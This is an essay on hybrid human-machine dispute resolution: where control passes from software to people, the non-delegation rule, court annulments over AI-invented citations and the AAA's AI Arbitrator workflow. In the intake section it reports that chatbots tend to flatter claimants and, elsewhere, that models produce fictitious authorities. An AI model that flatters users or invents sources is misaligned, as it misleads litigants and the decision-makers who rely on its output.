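# Hybrid human-machine dispute resolution: how control passes between people and automated systems, and where the handover should sit

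## Disputes, neutrals and the points where control can change hands

Hybrid dispute resolution settles or decides disputes through procedures that people and software run together. A program may take in the claim and summarize the evidence before a person hears the parties, or it may draft the whole decision for a person to check. Every such procedure has a handover, the point where control of a task or decision passes between person and machine. Judges, arbitration providers and researchers disagree about where it should occur.

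### Mediation, arbitration and courts

A neutral is the third party who helps disputants settle or decides between them. In mediation, the neutral helps the parties reach their own agreement. The definition used by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, specifies that a mediator lacks "the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". In adjudication, the neutral makes a binding decision. Courts adjudicate with the authority of the state, so a judgment binds even a defendant who did not consent to the case. Arbitration is adjudication by a private neutral whom the parties have agreed to, and the arbitrator's decision is called an award.

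Small-claims courts offer low-cost adjudication, and some already use software extensively. According to CNA's *How Singapore’s Small Claims Tribunals work*, Singapore's tribunals hear claims of up to S$20,000 (S$30,000 if both sides agree), do not let lawyers represent the parties, and finish most cases within four months. The parties file online and provide their own contracts, invoices, photographs and screenshots of messages. The tribunals received nearly 12,000 cases in 2024.

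A mediator cannot impose a settlement, and this matters more when software is involved. If a mediation program proposes a foolish settlement, either party can refuse it and lose only some time and perhaps some goodwill. If a program standing in for a judge makes the same mistake, the loser has to pay unless somebody with authority steps in. So in mediation the parties themselves are a check on the software, while adjudication needs a separate check, usually a human supervisor or a route of appeal. The parties' check is far from perfect. Someone who doesn't know what her case is worth may accept a poor proposal because it came from an official-looking system, and refusing is only easy if she has another way to pursue her case.

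### Online dispute resolution and the "fourth party"

Online dispute resolution (ODR) is dispute resolution carried out through software, with or without a human neutral. It developed alongside online shopping. Ethan Katsh, one of the field's founders, recalls in his 2011 history, *ODR*, that the US National Science Foundation banned commercial use of the internet until 1992. Before then, people had little to buy online and so little to quarrel about. Amazon and eBay opened in 1995, and the first law review articles on ODR, the first conference and the first significant projects followed in 1996. Buyers and sellers who lived far apart had small sums at stake, so most of them could not realistically go to court.

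In 1999 eBay asked Katsh's centre at the University of Massachusetts to try mediating disputes between its users. The pilot took in 200 disputes in two weeks by Katsh's count, or "over 150" by the centre's own count in NCTDR's *History*. Either figure was more than anyone had handled online before. By 2010 eBay was handling about 60 million disputes a year through a tiered process that used automation before people. In the Civil Justice Council interview *The Evolution of ODR*, Katsh guessed that the first 200 disputes had taken more human effort than the 60 million.

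In their 2001 book *Online Dispute Resolution*, Katsh and his colleague Janet Rifkin named the technology the "fourth party", an addition to the two disputants and the neutral. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy explain in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that the fourth party may either support the human neutral or replace them. Ten years after the book, Katsh thought the technology mostly supported the neutral, by making communication quicker and letting people work at a distance. He expected it to encroach on the neutral's role as software got better at processing information.

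That has at least partly happened. *Designing Ethical Online Dispute Resolution Systems* (Wing, Martinez, Katsh and colleagues, 2021) describes technology shaping negotiations "with or without a third party". An EU-funded research project studies what its designers call the "vanishing third party". According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project starts from the complaint that theories and rules of procedure still assume the neutral is human.

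### The stages of a procedure

In a hypothetical dispute, a roofer claims a homeowner owes $8,000 for work on her house. The homeowner says the roof leaks, and she has photographs.

A procedure for handling this dispute has up to eight stages: intake, exchange of positions, summary of evidence, negotiation, proposal, decision, reasons and review. Mediation stops at the proposal, and a short adjudication may skip the negotiation. The order can also vary. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), which has language models play out whole mediations, uses five stages and has the mediator make a first proposal before any bargaining starts. It also gives the mediator the facts ready-made, which the roofer and the homeowner will not do. Dividing a procedure into stages lets a designer apply software to one stage and leave the rest alone, a reason Katsh gave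 in the case of mediation, which consists of several linked processes.

At **intake** the roofer works out whether he has a claim and files it. Software can ask him screening questions, help with the forms and estimate what he might win. Singapore's courts have offered such an estimator for road accidents since 2020, and Justice Aidan Xu (2026), in *Technology in the Singapore Judiciary*, reports more than 13,000 simulations in its first year and a half. Many claimants now ask a general chatbot instead. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* cites a database of 295 Australian cases in which a court or tribunal found problematic use of AI, such as invented case law; people without lawyers accounted for 81% of the misuse. A lawyer sometimes has a duty to tell the roofer that his case is weak, but a chatbot has no such duty and tends to flatter, so a bad claim can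 enter the procedure looking better than it is.

In the **exchange of positions**, each side puts its case to the other. Software can translate, draft and tone down their messages. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe an experimental platform, LLMediator, that rewrites inflammatory messages in a more neutral tone, so that "you botched my roof" might reach the roofer as "the roof has leaked since you worked on it".

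Courts have been readiest to use language models for the **summary of evidence**. Singapore's tribunals use a tool built with the American company Harvey. A user picks documents from the case file and, after 10 to 15 minutes, receives a summary of each side's claims and the issues of fact and law, according to CNA's *Judiciary to launch generative AI tool to summarise cases* (2025). Magistrates got the tool first, in September 2025, and the Singapore Courts (2025) opened it to the parties that December. It relies on character recognition, which reads the text in an image. This works for a screenshot of a WhatsApp conversation but is presumably much less useful for photographs of a damp ceiling, which are most of the homeowner's evidence.

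There is now some experimental evidence on how well AI can mediate a **negotiation**. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play a seller in a quarrel over a refund and two hostile reviews, with a language model always playing the buyer. Some had no mediator, some had one of 50 people recruited online, and some had a pair of GPT-5 models. After each message, the smaller model rated the need to step in from one to ten, and the larger one wrote a message if the rating was above seven. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones and suggested trade-offs more often. It is less clear whether they also helped the parties find deals worth more to both, because that result was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices working from a short page of instructions, so the experiment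 is little evidence of how the software would compare with a professional. Trade-offs are still the right sort of thing to look for. The roofer may care most about being paid and the homeowner about a dry house, in which case a repair followed by payment would suit both better than arguing over the $8,000.

A **proposal** suggests a specific settlement to the parties. Software can generate one from what the parties have told it about their priorities, including things they would never tell each other. In mediation, a machine can do no more than propose, because the parties remain free to reject the settlement.

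To reach a **decision**, a person or a system has to determine whether the roof leaks, whether the roofer is to blame and how that affects the $8,000. Software can now produce such findings. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian provider of arbitration and mediation, says its aiADR platform identifies the issues in small-dollar disputes, makes findings of fact and law and reaches a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before release.

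**Reasons** should be considered separately from the decision, because a program can write them for a result that a person reached, or the reverse. Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, has argued that judicial authority rests on reasons as well as outcomes, because parties must be able to understand a decision, challenge its errors and seek review. According to The Business Times' *Red, amber or green*, this is why he would keep responsibility for judicial decisions with people. A language model can write fluent reasons, but they may not be what produced the result.

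The last point is **review**, when someone checks the work. Human review here means that a person examines a machine's output and has the power to change it. The Singapore courts' 2024 guide for court users does not accept a program's check as a substitute. Anyone who files an AI-assisted submission must check it independently against the sources, and The Business Times notes that asking a second AI is not enough.

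### Four ways of placing the handover

The simplest way to place a handover is **by stage**, with software working up to a fixed point in every case and a person taking over there. Singapore's courts sort tasks by traffic-light colour, as Menon explained in an interview for The Star's *Truth decay, echo chambers a challenge for Singapore courts* (2026). Translation and summaries are green. Tools that help people without lawyers organise their arguments are amber, because they may influence what the judge hears. Deciding cases and predicting judicial outcomes are red, and the courts are not considering them. In the roofing dispute, software would translate and condense the invoices and messages, and the magistrate would take over before anyone formed a view on the leak.

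A designer can instead sort **by type of case**, so that a machine handles some disputes from start to finish and a person handles others. The largest example that Xu gives is India's Virtual Courts for traffic offences, which run around the clock without a judge or litigant present. His speech gives two figures for the cases they have processed, more than 60 million and more than 101 million. Traffic fines differ greatly from private disputes, but the same sorting could work for small debts. A deferral rule, under which a system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person, might let software handle an unpaid invoice that nobody contests. Once the homeowner says that the roof leaks, the roofer's claim is contested and goes to a person.

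The third option is to hand over **at a party's request**. Xu says that Singapore is exploring automatic first determinations for some kinds of dispute, made either by AI or by rules derived from data. A dissatisfied party can then have a judge decide the matter in full. This is a form of escalation, which means a handover from machine to person triggered by a rule, a failure to settle or a party's request. Suppose the software determines that the homeowner owes $6,000. The case ends without a judge if both sides accept, but goes to a judge if she objects.

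This plan can probably be reconciled with the red light on machine decisions, because an assessment that either side can reject is closer to a mediator's proposal than to a judgment. That holds only while it is easy to ask for the judge, since a high fee or a long wait would make the assessment much more like a ruling.

Last, a person can take over **by reviewing a finished output**. The machine handles the case up to a draft award, and an arbitrator reads the draft, compares it with the file and changes it if necessary. In the dispute between the roofer and the homeowner, the arbitrator might receive a draft of several pages that awards $6,500 and already interprets the photographs. With handover on request, a person sees the case only if a party asks, but starts from the dispute itself, whereas a reviewer sees every case but starts from a complete answer.

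Real systems mix these placements. For example, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is meant for disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award (The National Law Review, *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*, 2026).

### Performing, overriding and answering

Performing a task, having the power to override the result and being answerable for it can fall to different parties, so knowing where the handover sits does not tell you who is in charge. A language model writes Singapore's summaries, and the magistrate can disregard them. But a disclaimer quoted by CNA warns that anyone who uses a summary in court must "take full responsibility for the contents". A homeowner who relies on one is therefore answerable for text that she did not write and may not be able to check.

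Under the American Arbitration Association's scheme, one person holds two of the roles. The software does most of the drafting, and the human arbitrator revises and issues the award and is responsible for it, according to the law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026). In mediation, the parties hold the power to override, which they use by refusing to settle.

The automatic first assessment is the difficult case because it is not obvious who should answer for a mistake that neither party challenges. Software makes the assessment, and a judge can replace it only if a party brings the judge in. If the right figure for the roof was $3,000 and both sides accept $6,000 because neither knows better, nobody with the power to correct the mistake has looked at it.

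## The view that a person must decide and the machine may only prepare

Many judges and arbitral institutions want to rule out decisions that nobody with authority has examined. They would let software translate, search and sort, but they want a person in control before any assessment of who should win begins. Their position rests on the non-delegation rule, which requires an appointed decision-maker to exercise the judgment personally. Courts applied this rule to clerks and committees long before language models existed.

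In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court applied this rule to AI, annulling an arbitrator's award after concluding that he had delegated his authority to an AI tool. The law firm Mayer Brown called this the first publicly reported annulment of an award for AI-generated reasoning (*Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, 2026).

### Why the judgment has to be personal

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court started from the fact that parties to arbitration can choose their arbitrator. They may choose someone for expertise, experience or availability, and they are entitled to expect a decision from that person. The parties in this case still had a choice, though only from a list of ten names. Litigants in court do not choose their judge, so the argument there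 has to start from the law that appoints the judge. *The right to a human judge*, by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, starts from the country's constitution, under which a judge is a fit and proper "woman or man" who swears an oath.

There is also an old maxim that whoever decides must hear the parties. If the roofer spends a morning explaining why the leak is not his fault, and somebody who was not in the room writes the decision, the decision-maker has not heard him. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, treats the maxim as the basis of the Quebec judgment, although Sheehan gives it only one sentence. In a documents-only dispute, hearing the parties means reading what they filed. An arbitrator who reads only a machine's summary may therefore break the maxim even if he writes the whole award himself.

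Sheehan spent longer on reasons. He quoted Quebec's Court of Appeal on how judges' first impressions may seem right until they try to justify them in writing. Drafting is then part of deciding, and a judge who skips it loses a chance to discover a mistake. Reasons also help the loser understand and challenge the result, as Singapore's Chief Justice has argued, but they can do so properly only if they actually produced that result. Justice Ingrid Opperman made the same point in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), writing that a judgment must reflect "the Judge's considered view" and not the output of an opaque process.

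Sheehan's remaining premise is that deliberations must be secret. Once arbitrators in Quebec begin to deliberate, they may not discuss the case with outsiders, so that the award expresses only their own opinion. He thought that putting confidential material into an AI tool might breach this duty, since the tool might later disclose it to other users. This worry is fair for some consumer chatbots, but it hardly applies to a system that a tribunal runs privately.

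If these premises are right, neither a clerk nor a program may take the decision. But the premises are not equally strong. The one about choice is a strong objection to an arbitrator delegating in secret, but a much weaker one when the parties have agreed to the delegation. In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa held that an arbitrator must perform his duties alone "unless the parties agree otherwise". It also said that an assistant may never usurp the decision, so it is unclear how far such an agreement can go. Milo's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026) argues that parties to an arbitration can always give AI a more substantive role, provided they know what they are agreeing to. Litigants can't waive a judge's oath in the same way, so the rule looks like a default in arbitration and much firmer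 in court.

The premise that reasons must come before the result is hard to enforce, because readers of a judgment can't tell which came first, even when a person wrote all of it. It works better as a duty on the judge than as a test that another court can apply to the finished text.

### The award with the invented authorities

The Quebec dispute was about empty places in residential care. A care provider called Osman signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec, in August 2019. It admitted its first client under them only in July 2022 and wanted payment for the period in between, an estimated C$1,225,000. The authority refused in 2021. The national agreement governing the contracts allowed providers 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, gave notice in August 2024, almost three years after the refusal. The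 arbitrator heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because it was too late.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. One was that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for bringing a claim. Sheehan rejected this because an arbitrator's mistake of law is not a ground for annulment in Quebec and, in any case, the Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable notice clause in a construction dispute.

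Their other ground concerned AI. The arbitrator had relied on five authorities for his own reasoning: a scholarly article, three court decisions and an arbitral award. Every other case in his award appeared only in his summary of the parties' arguments. Nobody could find the article, and the citations for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that the arbitral award he cited did not exist. A similar reference led to a real tribunal decision, but it concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, and the arbitrator needed an example of a 30-day limit in a contract.

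The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan replied that civil cases are decided on the balance of probabilities. Since all the legal authorities supporting the reasoning were fictitious, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abandoned his role of checking the result.

That was not yet enough for annulment. Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure has a closed list of grounds, which does not include AI use but does include failure to follow the applicable arbitration procedure. Sheehan treated delegation as such a failure. He required a violation significant enough to call the integrity of the process into question, not a trivial irregularity that could not have affected the outcome. A court that finds a significant violation then weighs how serious it was in that arbitration, whether it undermined the proceedings and how far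 it affected the award. Here the invented cases were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that the arbitrator would have reconsidered after properly examining the law. Sheehan set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

He said that arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks, translation and help with citations, and may consult colleagues, as long as they stay responsible for the drafting. An award with a wrong citation, or one that an arbitrator drafted with AI, will not necessarily be overturned, because the use may have been minimal or have concerned a less important issue. He did not decide what would happen on an ordinary appeal, where a correct decision might stand despite the same defect. He also distinguished cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. In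 those cases, judges had upheld the immigration decisions because the evidence showed that an officer had made them.

Lawyers have drawn different lessons from this. In *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, the Canadian firm BLG read the principle as allowing decision-makers to have assistance but not to delegate. Blake (2026) gave stricter advice in her title, *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*. Her rule is simpler to follow, but it goes well beyond what Sheehan held.

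The weak step in Sheehan's judgment is the inference from invented citations that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. An arbitrator could read the file, decide that the claim was late, and only then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be careless, and his stated reasons would be worthless, but he would have decided the case himself. Sheehan did not distinguish between the two possibilities. Perhaps he didn't need to, because the parties were entitled to real reasons and did not get them either way.

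The arbitrator may also have reached the right result, given what the Court of Appeal had said about notice clauses. But the judgment records an argument that another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way, so a rehearing may not be pointless. The annulment protects the way the dispute is decided, but it means the parties must arbitrate again.

Courts elsewhere may follow Sheehan, because the Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which states enforce each other's arbitral awards. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, most courts that apply the treaty look for a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award. Some require the objecting party to show that the outcome would have been different. Osman might have struggled to show that, but it only had to persuade Sheehan that a reasonable party could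 suspect the outcome would have been different.

### Proving that a machine did the reasoning

The Quebec arbitrator left unusually clear traces, but Opperman had a more ambiguous record in *FJL v TGO*, a dispute between divorced parents over whether their children should stay at a private school. An acting judge had ruled for the mother. Before the appeal, the father's lawyers checked the citations in one of the acting judge's judgments and listed 11 discrepancies, although Webber Wentzel count 12 in the court's own table. Some real cases had the wrong references, and some quotations included passages from other judgments. The acting judge had also cited *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, which did not exist, five times. The mother's counsel had not supplied any of this.

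Two of the three appeal judges declined to discuss AI. The third, Opperman, agreed with them on the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* reference. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not been able to answer and she considered it improper to ask him in private. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to a hearing before a court. Webber Wentzel note that this remark does not bind later courts. Opperman then reconsidered the order under existing law, confirmed it, and said she would send her judgment to the body that disciplines South African lawyers.

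She also described a much stricter approach. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India held in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank* that a decision containing even "an iota" of hallucinated material is no decision in law, whether or not the material affected the outcome. This rule avoids the guesswork about the judge's reasoning that Sheehan's test partly requires, but it also means that one hallucinated footnote could void an otherwise sound judgment.

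Both courts detected the use of AI through false citations. Judges can catch delegation this way only while the tools make things up, and better tools will probably remove that evidence. If an arbitrator adopts a model's reasoning wholesale and every citation is correct, the parties still lose what the non-delegation rule is meant to protect, but nothing in the award will show it.

A customer of Valve, which runs the Steam games platform, lost an antitrust arbitration in January 2025 and asked a US court to set the award aside, partly on the ground that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* cites legal observers who called it the first case to seek a ruling on the question. The evidence was thin, as the petition reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His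 Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) shows. The customer objected that the award contained facts nobody had put before the arbitrator, such as a remark about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and it suggested an AI.

According to Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the petitioner also alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanted to finish before a trip, and that the award came 15 days after the last briefs. All of this is compatible with a person writing in a hurry. A chatbot's opinion on who wrote a paragraph is very weak evidence. Valve pointed out that the petition itself included a quotation attributed to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

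No court has ruled on the allegation. In December 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) for lack of jurisdiction, because the petition raised no question of federal law and the customer had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake. He had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. Valve said a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award. AI drafting is most attractive for small claims, which in the United States are also the least likely to reach a federal judge who could rule on whether it is allowed.

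A duty to disclose AI use would help with proof. Webber Wentzel explain that litigants can rarely get evidence any other way because the law protects a judge's deliberations from disclosure and presumes that judges honour their oath. Official guidance is divided. Judges in England and Wales are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and New Zealand's guidance says that judges need not disclose chatbot use. But the Council of Europe's guidelines of December 2025 say that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision generative AI assisted. South Africa may go further. According to media reports, a draft policy there would require judges to name the tool and describe its contribution whenever that contribution was material.

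### The assistant who drafted the award

Judges have long used clerks, and arbitrators have long used secretaries, some of whom write first drafts. If a young lawyer may do that, it is not obvious why a program may not. The 2002 South African case is the best test of the comparison, because the losing side complained specifically about the assistant's drafting.

The arbitrator was an attorney who had practised for about forty years. His assistant was Dario Milo, who now writes about AI and the courts. The parties had agreed to the assistant and his hourly fee but never defined his role. After the award, the losing sellers realized from the fee notes that Milo had drafted it, and claimed that he had really made the decision.

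The judges asked "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", and found that he had. He and Milo had discussed the merits throughout. Before Milo wrote anything, the arbitrator had told him his views on the issues, the result he intended and how to structure the award. The arbitrator disagreed with parts of Milo's draft, and spent 15 hours considering it, discussing it with Milo and redrafting it to express his own views. No evidence contradicted his account, and the fee notes supported it.

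Much depends on whether the arbitrator forms a view before seeing a draft. Here the arbitrator did so, the assistant wrote the view down, and the arbitrator corrected the text. An arbitrator could use a language model in the same way, by dictating his findings and asking for a draft, and there seems to be no principled objection to that if he checks the result as thoroughly. If he asks for the draft before forming any view, he may still reach an independent judgment, but he will have read the model's answer first. How often people depart from what a machine gives them is an empirical question, and most small claims will get far less than fifteen hours.

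A model differs from a clerk in other ways. Milo took detailed notes at the hearing, so he had heard the parties too. He could also be expected to know whether he had looked a case up or made it up. A model will produce a fictitious authority in the same confident style as a real one, which makes the draft harder to check than its fluency suggests. The sellers in 2002 found out about the drafting because the assistant charged by the hour, whereas a chatbot subscription leaves no such record.

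People can break the rule without software. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell report in *Arbitration: righting wrongs* that in *DJP v DJO* (2025), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an award that was nearly half copied, almost word for word, from earlier awards. A person had signed it and real authorities presumably supported it, yet the parties could fairly doubt that anyone had thought about their case. A court therefore has to ask whether the appointed person considered the dispute, not just who typed the text.

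### Whether a summary can decide a case

Most people who hold this view regard summaries as safe. Opperman and Singapore's courts both treat summarizing as assistance. Opperman cited the English judge Lord Justice Birss, who had ChatGPT summarize an area of law for a judgment and called the tool "jolly useful". Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between using AI to help process information and asking for its view on a legal issue that the tribunal must decide, which it treats as difficult to assess.

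The 2002 case gives a reason to doubt that summaries are always safe. The buyer of a pharmaceutical business had paid the sellers a second instalment of R13.5 million, then said it had paid by mistake. It wanted to set that payment against R1.8 million in interest that it admitted owing on the first instalment. Under the contract, the second instalment fell due if any of three conditions was met, so the buyer had to prove that none had been. The arbitrator considered only the condition about a deal with a different company. He wrongly believed that neither side was relying on another condition, an earnings target, which the sellers had raised in passing in their written argument. The appeal judges thought that he would presumably have rejected the buyer's claim without this error, but they let the award stand because an honest mistake is not misconduct.

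So leaving an issue off the list of live issues probably cost the sellers R1.8 million. A person made that mistake, but a program could easily make it too, because it has to drop something when it condenses hundreds of pages, and it may well drop a point that a party makes only briefly. The arbitrator who reads the summary then sincerely exercises his own judgment, but on a case with one of its issues missing.

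A summary's wording can matter as much as its omissions. The Quebec arbitration depended almost entirely on whether the 90-day limit was a limitation period or a notice requirement. Quebec law forbids parties to change a limitation period by contract, but the Court of Appeal has allowed clauses that require notice before a right to sue arises. A summary could accurately describe the issue as "whether the contract may shorten the limitation period", which would point toward a decision for Osman, or as "whether Osman gave notice in time", which would point toward one for the health authority.

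A chronology with links to the documents is less dangerous in this way, because readers can easily check it against the file and will often find a mistake when they do. A list of issues is riskier because readers have no particular reason to look for an issue that is missing. In the roofing dispute, a program could safely put the messages and invoices in date order. But if it listed whether the roof leaks as the only question for the magistrate, it would leave out whether the roofer caused the leak, which is perhaps his whole case. The parties are most likely to notice an omission, so showing them the list before the decision is an obvious safeguard. It will work less well for someone without a lawyer, who may not know that a point matters legally.

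If this is right, the maxim that whoever decides must hear the case sets a stricter limit than the ban on delegated drafting. The decider could use a summary to find her way around a file but not as a substitute for reading it, so much of the time saved would be lost.

### How arbitral institutions word the rule

Several arbitral bodies have written the non-delegation rule into guidelines, which usually aren't binding unless the parties adopt them. The guidelines agree that the arbitrator must make the decision, but they differ more on research and disclosure.

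The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body based in London, is the most restrictive about the work that comes before a decision. Its 2025 guideline tells arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers and to avoid delegating tasks such as legal research or the interpretation of facts if this could influence a decision. Read literally, that covers most useful research, because useful research can influence a decision. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), in its 2024 guidelines, forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate but concentrates on the decision itself. AI may not replace the arbitrator's own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence, which leaves room for tools that support that analysis.

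The SVAMC guidelines set no general duty to disclose AI use and leave disclosure to the circumstances of each case. Reynolds, writing on the SVAMC website, advises arbitrators to disclose AI use that materially assists their drafting. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the ICDR, ask for disclosure in their 2025 guidance when AI materially affects the process or the reasoning. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) leaves disclosure to the arbitrator's discretion. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm recommends disclosing any use of AI to research or interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts, whether or not the use is material. According to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration*, the 2026 rules of the KCAB, South Korea's main arbitral institution, encourage the participants to discuss AI early in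 the case.

The Stockholm wording seems the most useful of these because an arbitrator can easily say whether he asked a program to interpret the evidence. To say whether AI "materially" affected his reasoning, he would have to judge his own susceptibility to influence, which people are not good at.

### Where the EU's AI Act draws the line

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats the line between preparing and deciding as a question of legal classification. It imposes much heavier duties for systems in its high-risk category than for others. That category includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to specific facts. It also includes systems meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, though the Act's preamble limits this to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award clearly has such effects,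 but a mediator's proposal has none until the parties accept it, so it is less certain whether mediation software is high-risk.

The Act draws the line earlier than the courts have. Sheehan and Opperman both treated research as ordinary assistance, but under the Act a legal research tool for judges is presumptively high-risk. The consequence is milder, though, because a high-risk system is lawful if its suppliers and users meet their duties, whereas a delegated judgment is not lawful at all. The preamble states that final decision-making must remain human, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself create a prohibition.

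Purely administrative tasks, such as the preamble's examples of anonymizing judgments and handling communication between staff, fall outside the category. A system with a listed use can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome, and does one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, or improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft. It may detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided that it does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. Or it may carry out a preparatory task, such as the preamble's examples of indexing, searching and translation. None of these four jobs exempts a system that profiles individuals.

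Translating the roofer's messages should therefore be exempt. A summary that picks out the issues is harder to classify. It is preparatory in the ordinary sense, but it also interprets the facts and, as the 2002 case suggests, can settle the outcome. A supplier who wanted the exemption for such a tool would have to argue that it does not materially influence decisions, which is difficult when magistrates are supposed to rely on it.

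The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a European court or arbitral institution can introduce a summarizing tool without settling whether it counts as high-risk under the Act.

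## The view that a machine may draft the decision and a person approve it

Some arbitration providers let software analyse the dispute and write a draft award, which a human arbitrator then corrects and signs. The best-known system of this kind is the AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched in November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. Its chief advocate was Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court. She led the AAA until 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*.

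### The case for a machine's draft

Many disputes are too small to arbitrate, because somebody has to read the file, work out the law and write reasons, and a small claim can need nearly as much of this work as a large one. Allan Stitt, the president of ADR Chambers, gives this as the reason for building aiADR, which charges a fixed fee and takes less than two months. The National Law Review reports that McCormack has made a similar argument about growing caseloads and the rising cost of litigation. If the roofer would otherwise write off his $8,000, the fair comparison is between a checked machine draft and no decision.

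Another argument for machine drafting is that a program can go through every invoice and message for very little money. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, puts the arbitrator's flat fee under the AAA's fast-track construction procedure at $1,750 in 2024. The South African arbitrator in the 2002 case spent 15 hours on his assistant's draft alone. At that flat fee he would have earned less than $120 an hour, even before counting time spent reading the file, so few arbitrators will take such care over a small claim.

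It can also show the parties what it has understood while they can still correct it. In the 2002 case, this might have kept the sellers' point about the earnings target from being overlooked. Partly for this reason, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than a typical AAA arbitration.

In *Practical Exposure to AI*, the AAA's technology chief, Didia (2026), sets the benchmark for the drafts at "human parity" with arbitrators, and the AAA doesn't claim that they are perfect. Because a person signs the decision, the loser still gets it from someone who had the power to decide differently.

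### From filing to award

Descriptions of the AI Arbitrator differ on when the human arbitrator becomes involved. Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that the arbitrator reviews the case once the award has been drafted. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) said the same shortly before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. But according to the AAA's current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the arbitrator edits the program's summaries of the key issues and then comments on its analysis of them before the program drafts the award. The AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026 support this order, because they describe how arbitrators have to give feedback on the key issues before they can set the amounts.

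The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require only that the arbitrator review the draft, and make any earlier intervention optional. The association could therefore drop the earlier checks by changing its software, without amending the rules.

| Step | Who does the work | Who can correct it | What the parties see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The claimant files online and the respondent agrees | The AAA can reject an incomplete filing | Everything |
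| Submissions | The parties upload statements, evidence and law, and the AI describes them | The parties | The AI's descriptions |
| Appointment | The AI picks an arbitrator from the AAA's roster | Either party can object, and the AAA can disqualify | The arbitrator's name and disclosures |
| Case summary | The AI sets out claims, positions, key issues and a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator considers their comments | The summary |
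| Issue analysis | The AI summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator, then analyses them | The arbitrator edits the summaries and comments on the analysis | Not the analysis |
| Draft award | The AI | The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part | Nothing |
| Final award | The arbitrator signs | The arbitrator, but only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors | The signed award |

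The roofer's claim looks suitable, since it has two parties, asks for money and needs no witnesses. He files, and the homeowner has ten business days to agree. If she refuses, the AAA refunds his fee, and the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration if their contract provides for that. If she agrees, each side has ten business days for its submission, and the roofer has ten more to reply. Neither the program nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside the submissions. That rule would have excluded the facts that Valve's customer complained about.

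The parties can edit the program's descriptions of their own papers, but they can only comment on the later case summary. If the summary leaves out whether the roofer caused the leak, he can still point this out before the program analyses the issues. He can't comment on the analysis, so if the program treats a photograph from before his repair as proof that the repair failed, only the arbitrator can notice.

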